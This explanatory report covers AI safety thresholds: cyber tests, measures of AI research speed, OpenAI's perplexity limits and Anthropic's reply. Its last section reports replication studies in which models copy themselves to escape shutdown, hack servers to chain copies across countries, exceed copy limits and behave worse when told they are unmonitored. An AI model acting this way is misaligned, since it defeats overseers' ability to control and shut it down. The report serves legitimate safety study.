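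If exposure fell in line with the refusal rate, Astra's would be 8.5% of the public level, well above the 1.5% that Anterola and colleagues calculated for a less capable model. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. Someone who can keep trying may get further than a single refusal rate suggests, since ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one getting through. But repeated attempts can also expose an account to monitoring, which the refusal rate doesn't capture.

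### When every leading model passes

When the proposed minimum appeared in July 2026, it was already too late to serve as a warning, because two leading models had completed The Last Ones in April. By December, AISI had seen models defeat a much harder network. For frontier developers, a rule triggered by completing The Last Ones would in effect always require strong cyber safeguards. That could still be useful, especially for a company whose own policy has no cyber threshold, but a developer could not use it to decide whether its next model needs more protection than its last.

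The rule matters more in practice for developers that are catching up, especially those that let anyone download their models. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable downloadable model it had tested, got about as far through The Last Ones as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. If that gap had stayed the same, downloadable models would have matched the leading models from April by about November. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether downloadable models would make the same large jump that those leading models had made.

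A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, and those users can often undo the model's training to refuse requests. The common minimum would therefore raise the question of whether to publish the weights at all. The proposal does not directly resolve this, because it requires "enhanced safeguards" without specifying which ones are enough.

A higher rung for the leading developers would need a test that their models still sometimes fail. Zero Energy no longer qualifies in its current form. Mathur reports that AISI plans to isolate Zero Energy's sections better and to test models from both outside and inside the network. A test of whether models can avoid detection may be a better candidate. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A range with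 a security team that responds to intruders would test evasion, which matters far more in a real network than it did in The Last Ones.

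## Common measures for the pace of AI progress

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for AI that automates AI research on the speed of AI progress. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they could start from a recognisable harm and work back to a capability. Automated AI research has no single harm to start from and mainly makes other dangers arrive sooner. It also has no precedent, and they think a risk model of it isn't feasible yet. Faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare for each danger. It also gives developers less time to understand a model before they build its successor, which makes them more likely to lose control of one.

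They add that faster progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it makes every other risk arrive sooner. But a speed threshold doesn't include an estimate of harm. Righetti could roughly estimate how many deaths a ten-point uplift implied, and people could then debate whether that number was tolerable. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI progress at twice its normal speed.

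### Three definitions of fast progress

Anterola and colleagues compare Anthropic's wording from April 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic has revised its policy twice since then, and OpenAI has announced a revision of its own.

| Developer | Speed | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | As much progress in one year as in two normal ones | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
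| OpenAI | A generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "sustainably for several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | None stated | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the pace of progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective computing power grows ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

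Twice the normal speed and five times the normal speed look like very different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues argue that they can represent the same amount of extra progress:

extra progress = (speed − 1) × duration

A developer that progresses at twice the normal speed for 12 months gains (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress. A developer that progresses at five times the normal speed for three months gains the same amount, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. If capability grows exponentially at a normal yearly rate of *r*, both developers end up ahead of the normal trend by a factor of e^*r*, which is one normal year's growth.

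The match assumes that "several months" means three. If OpenAI means six, its threshold represents two extra years. The derivation also assumes that progress in 2024, OpenAI's reference year, was no faster than in 2018–2024, the period Anthropic used in earlier versions of its policy.

Even if both assumptions hold, the thresholds are equal only in the total gain. A developer that progressed at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without meeting OpenAI's condition, and so would one that progressed at four times the speed for one year.

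Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold version as the common minimum. A model crosses this threshold if it causes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose it because it takes more advanced AI to reach. A developer that has reached five times the normal speed has also exceeded double, and Google DeepMind's "substantially" is loose enough to include a fivefold increase, so all three companies have already implicitly accepted the threshold. However, it takes effect later than Anthropic's own.

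### An index built from many benchmarks

Applying the threshold requires a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. They preferred it to METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which they thought was close to saturation in May 2026.

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in educational testing. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model has an ability and a benchmark has a difficulty. In a common form of the method,

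expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. In an invented example with *s* = 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 and another with an ability of 160 take three benchmarks:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score at ability 150 | Score at ability 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 99% |
| 150 | 50% | 73% |
| 190 | 2% | 5% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the two models clearly. Because the index includes tests of many difficulties, it can cover several years of progress, and it doesn't saturate until all of its benchmarks have. Two models that share no benchmark can still get comparable scores if results from other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

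Comparing speeds also requires a point to mean the same thing at 150 as at 125. In the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, whatever the model's starting score. But each point may not add the same amount to what a model can do in a research laboratory.

Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, often called AECI. According to the page *Epoch AI*, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones, and outsiders can't recalculate them. An auditor would have to get access to Anthropic's data or use Epoch's index.

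### Claude Mythos Preview under two thresholds

Anterola and colleagues apply their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the first two models to complete AISI's simulated company network. They estimate the normal speed from the year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Comparison | Scores | Time | Points per year | Multiple of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 days | 16.4 | 1 |
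| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 days | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 days | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The second row is the official result, because the rule requires at least three months between the models. Anthropic gained 16 points in each of the first two rows, over 357 days in the first and 134 days in the second. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the normal speed.

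Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, so they may be slightly off. If all four scores behind the official result were off by one point, the ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4. Both values are below the common threshold of 5 and above Anthropic's factor of 2.

Anthropic's threshold requires more than a ratio above 2. The policy compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", and it must be plausible that automation substantially caused the doubling. More staff or computing power could also make the index rise faster. The automation must also be of a kind that could accelerate progress even more if the trend continued.

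METR has repeatedly been less certain than Anthropic of the company's conclusions about automated research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this danger. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can automate all research.

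Anthropic published another risk report in August, covering the models it had on 15 July, and judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but says it is "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns speed, and a developer can speed up without yet having a model that could cause a catastrophe.

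### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for that review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

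On Anthropic's version of the index, the main measurement, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

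The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its training compute more quickly. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed when the speedup began in late 2025.

The estimated speedup depends on the baseline. If progress runs at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would run at about 1.2 times the old speed. Anthropic's speedup is then 2 when compared with the past, but 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, when compared with the present without AI. The second comparison is closer to the policy's wording, though Anthropic could reasonably defend either. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also leaves room for a result on either side of 2.

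Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had "already been crossed". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and adds that several researchers had expected much less acceleration. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn.)

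Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

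METR estimates that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as previously took roughly two. That is the extra year that both thresholds represent in the equivalence, but the common threshold would not have applied, because even METR's highest figure is well below 5. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that every company could accept, and they found one. But a company can gain the whole extra year at a moderate speed without the common threshold requiring it to change anything.

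Outsiders can't fully check METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. His argument is plausible, and it would apply to almost any audit of research speed, because competitors can use the evidence that best explains an acceleration to speed up their own research.

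### Research speed is hard to see from outside

Under the proposed rule, a developer can change its measured speed by changing a release date. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 61 days, the same 16 points would have taken 195 days, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.83 even though the research had not slowed. A delay made without any bad motive, such as the six-week one Anthropic announced in November for security reasons, would have the same effect.

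Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but companies don't always publish that date. METR's data included three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thought someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the trend was otherwise unchanged.

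The rule also measures progress only after it has happened. Mythos Preview's high score reflects research that Anthropic did before the model existed, with help from earlier models, and doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up the next round of research. Anterola and colleagues consider this a reason for companies to accept the rule, because future progress will probably be faster than the measured progress. But by the time anyone can confirm that a developer has crossed the threshold, the developer has already gained a year on the normal trend.

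One alternative is to measure whether AI can do research work, since that ability should appear before its full effect on progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known such measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

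In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The 2025 paper had estimated a doubling every seven months since 2019, so the pace has nearly doubled (7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.9). This agrees with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it's only a loose check because the tasks have changed and, according to the 2025 paper, the trend might already have sped up in 2024. The acceleration would be smaller against a 2024 baseline.

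A long time horizon doesn't necessarily mean fast research. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate such gains, but bottlenecks could also explain much of the gap. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, discusses a case where AI speeds up coding but not the rest of a researcher's job. If coding takes half the time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time. The researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed.

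OpenAI has published a different measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Automation is spreading unevenly, and the tasks agents still fail may hold up the rest, so these figures can't be used to work out how much sooner OpenAI's next model will be ready.

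In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI could be a major source of progress without raising its overall speed, but they leave it unclear whether Google DeepMind thinks it is approaching its own threshold.

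The three companies may be moving at different speeds, but nobody can compare their answers directly because they use different indices, periods and explanations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for public reporting: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how developers allocate their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations ongoing access to its internal data.

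### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

A limit on how capable models may become avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to establish a normal speed or decide whether AI caused the latest improvement. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the post's two principles: developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which they could raise over time, and they should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

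Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that does what its developers intend could escape human control if it is far beyond human understanding. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and that this hurt its competitive position. Common limits would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. The requirements for passing the first limit should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

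To measure how capable a model is, they suggest perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

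Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is 1.39.

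Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then use other methods to draw out abilities the model has acquired. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so a measure of it should remain useful after today's benchmarks have saturated, and regardless of how much of the research AI does.

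Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in support. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, a model in that range has a perplexity of about 2, which means its uncertainty about the next token is roughly that of a coin toss.

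He worries most about AI that discovers better methods of pretraining. He thinks a burst of such discoveries, like the one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. Developers would therefore commit not to cross a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for today's programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

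OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR attributed most of the progress at Anthropic to AI. A speed threshold that depends on the cause could therefore apply differently to two equally fast developers, while a perplexity limit would apply to both in the same way.

### Different tokens and different texts

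Two developers can get different perplexities from models that predict equally well, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a rival's model also gives the whole text in the example a probability of 1/64, but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, half that of the first model.

Dividing by the length of the text itself solves this problem. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits of information, since 2⁶ = 64. If the text takes up 12 bytes of storage, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, suggested that developers might need to use this unit.

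AI companies would still have to agree on which text to use, because some kinds are easier to predict than others. Code, for example, is often easier to predict than conversation because it follows stricter rules. Pachocki's main figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which most competitors can't use. OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use it, and Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Microsoft also used OpenAI's method of splitting text into tokens, so it could compare the result directly and place its model close to the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's account and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considered this possible but unlikely.

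A shared test would have to use text that none of the models had seen in training. If developers published the text so that everyone could check the scores, it would soon end up in training data. If they kept it secret, a trusted outsider would have to run the test.

Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only a fifth. Equally spaced limits could therefore allow much larger jumps in ability at some steps than at others.

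### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining scores and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit, above all that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success.

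Kaplan compared perplexity with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while perplexity barely changed. That rise equals about 16 months of progress at the normal speed Anterola and colleagues calculated for Anthropic. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index at almost the same perplexity.

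Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once something depends on it. To stay within a limit, a company could make its model look worse at prediction, for instance by training it on less text of the kind used in the test. Even without cheating, developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

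He gave some evidence that this would be a bad trade. On Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour decreased as the pretrained models got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's objections, which is that developers held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better training methods. They might then advance even faster once the limit rose.

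Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are a weaker argument against that proposal than against using perplexity alone, which OpenAI had not suggested. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Perplexity would have missed most of the progress in the first period but registered the improvement in the second, when OpenAI's models made their largest advances in mathematics and hacking. Mowshowitz adds that this doesn't prove better prediction caused those advances, because many things were improving at once.

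Both measures are probably better guides to AI progress than the amount of computing used in training. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the figure that California and New York use to set the scope of their laws. Developers have learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a compute threshold does not account for that improvement.

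Kaplan favours combining several measures rather than setting a single limit. These include benchmark indices such as ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and auditors working inside companies. This approach would cover reinforcement learning, but it would be harder to turn into one rule because developers would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results. Anthropic's version of ECI also depends on private benchmarks, just as OpenAI's perplexity figures depend on private code.

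Others welcomed the figures but did not settle the dispute. Cotra called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits, and Mowshowitz wanted every leading developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one. Lorica thought progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models deserved at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

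Kaplan also suggested that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to help build its successor. This would directly slow the feedback from one model to the next, without anyone having to agree on a score. To check that a company had waited, auditors would still need to see which models its researchers were using.

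## The self-replication red line: one prohibition, different tests

Developers can use a limit on perplexity or research speed to decide when to add safeguards. Some researchers would rather prohibit certain abilities outright. Twenty-four scientists and governance experts signed a statement in March 2024 proposing five such prohibitions, or red lines, after meeting in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

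IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that AI must never be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The other four red lines cover power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deceiving designers or regulators about whether a system might cross any of the other lines.

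### What the wording leaves open

An AI model consists of files, and copying files is trivial, so the prohibition presumably means more than making a duplicate. The wording leaves several questions open:

- Is a copy on the system's own machine enough, or must the system get onto another one?
- Must it obtain the computing power, and the money to pay for it, by itself?
- Must the copy survive when people try to shut it down?
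- Must the system do all this without anyone asking?

The signatories' red line on power seeking concerns actions, but their line on self-replication prohibits the ability to replicate, so a system could cross it without ever copying itself. The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. If a researcher tells a system to copy itself and then leaves it alone, the system has approval but no assistance, which is a breach on a strict reading but not on a lenient one.

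The signatories asked for ways to test whether systems cross the red lines, to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of that happening. They said developers should have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. At a follow-up meeting in September 2024, participants proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would prepare jointly for emergencies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Three months later, before anyone had agreed on a test, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed the self-replication line.

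### Fudan University and RepliBench

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". To succeed, the model had to create a separate, working copy with the same functions, without human help. The researchers chose downloadable models because a copy of a system built on OpenAI's o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers.

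Neither model ever refused. In one failed attempt, a system trying to clear a conflict shut down its own model, which ended the run. The researchers also reported that a system could avoid shutdown by replicating, but they had added code that told it to copy itself when someone tried to switch it off. This result shows that a person could use replication to keep an AI running, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose to do so.

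Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the earlier work to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Larger models generally did better. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach with RepliBench, published in April 2025, which divides replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. Its 20 tests include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of them.

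| | Fudan, December 2024 | Fudan, March 2025 | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A working copy on the local device | A working copy on a device the system can access | Completing separate tasks that replication would require |
| Attempts | 10 per model | 10 per model | Normally 10 per task |
| Result | Alibaba's model: 9 of 10; Meta's: 5 of 10 | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once | Best model of early 2023: under 5%; two models in summer 2025: over 60% |
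| Researchers' conclusion | Both systems crossed the red line | The 11 systems can replicate | Models are unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions |

These conclusions differ largely because the researchers defined replication differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". Fudan's main experiments could not meet that definition because the researchers told the models to replicate. The researchers also supplied the hardware, so the systems did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or hide from anyone. An official would have found the red line crossed in 2024 under Fudan's definition but not under AISI's.

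Pan and colleagues argued that their test was more demanding because it required a complete copy that could replicate again, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested only component skills. This is a fair criticism of component tests, but a system that makes a complete copy of itself in an easy setting may not be able to do so in a hard one.

Definitions may not explain the whole difference. In AISI's tests, models were weakest at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access, yet Fudan's systems did roughly the first of these. The most likely reason is that Fudan's test environment was prepared for copying. In the first Fudan study, each system started in a folder containing its own code and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies.

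A component score is also hard to convert into a chance of replicating. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average score is 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6%. If it can try each stage three times without anyone noticing, the chance rises to about 38%. The same average could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on how well defenders detect failed attempts.

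In RepliBench's original headline result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts reaches that level.

### Replication after a break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in one test (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers told AI models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The commercial models could not access their own weights, so they copied one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead.

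| Model | Weights copied | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

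The 81% figure for Opus 4.6 does not measure self-replication under either Fudan's definition or the Beijing statement, because Opus copied a different, weaker model. To copy itself, it would first have had to steal its own weights from Anthropic. The clearest case of self-replication is Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its attempts and runs on a single data-centre processor.

How refusals are counted also changes the figures. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, so it made a working copy in only 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for a test of ability, particularly with downloadable models, whose safety training users can remove.

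In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the initial instruction. Such chains are unlikely to succeed on the first try. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, so its chance of succeeding at all three with one attempt at each would be about 0.1%.

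However, a low success rate would not stop a system that can keep trying. If each copy makes 20 attempts and 6% succeed, it produces 1.2 new copies on average, and the number of copies grows. With 10 attempts, it produces 0.6, and the copies die out if defenders keep removing them. The number of suitable targets may therefore matter more than the success rate.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding targets that have both a powerful graphics processor and a weakness the AI can exploit. In the experiments, the researchers gave the models the target's address, planted one simple flaw and installed no defences. Hacking is a smaller obstacle than it was in May, because OpenAI's newest models have now taken over AISI's hardened practice network.

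As models got better at self-replication, developers relaxed their own rules on it. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy originally required its third tier of safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay a release. One possible defence of these changes is that the ability is dangerous only if a model is inclined to use it or a person tells it to. Developers who rely on that defence need good tests of whether a model is inclined to replicate, and they cannot use it for models that anyone can download and instruct.

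### Copying without an instruction

By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously in its tests. Other researchers have seen unprompted copying, but in situations they designed to encourage it. In the second Fudan study, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself to another machine. Air and colleagues also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were managing an overloaded service. Whether such behavior counts as spontaneous depends on how much pressure testers are allowed to apply.

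Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The framework pairs each red line with an earlier "yellow line" that serves as a warning, an idea from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter checks and safeguards.

To set the lines, researchers ask where people would use the AI, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. The red line is an unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. The two lines create three zones:

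| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the zones to 18 models. The researchers converted test results into safety scores and compared them with each model's general ability. In one test for uncontrolled AI research, they told models that they were either monitored or unmonitored, then tried to get harmful answers from them. The attempts succeeded 13% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 when it was told it was monitored and 35% when it was told it was not. The 22-point gap gave the model a safety score of 1 − 22/100 = 0.78. The laboratory still placed every model in the green zone for this danger after a second test found no comparable gap.

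No model reached the red zone for any danger. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. In the replication test, the models managed an online service under heavy demand without being told to copy themselves. Some made far too many copies, though equally capable models kept to the limits. A threat of shutdown led some models to copy themselves even though this was prohibited.

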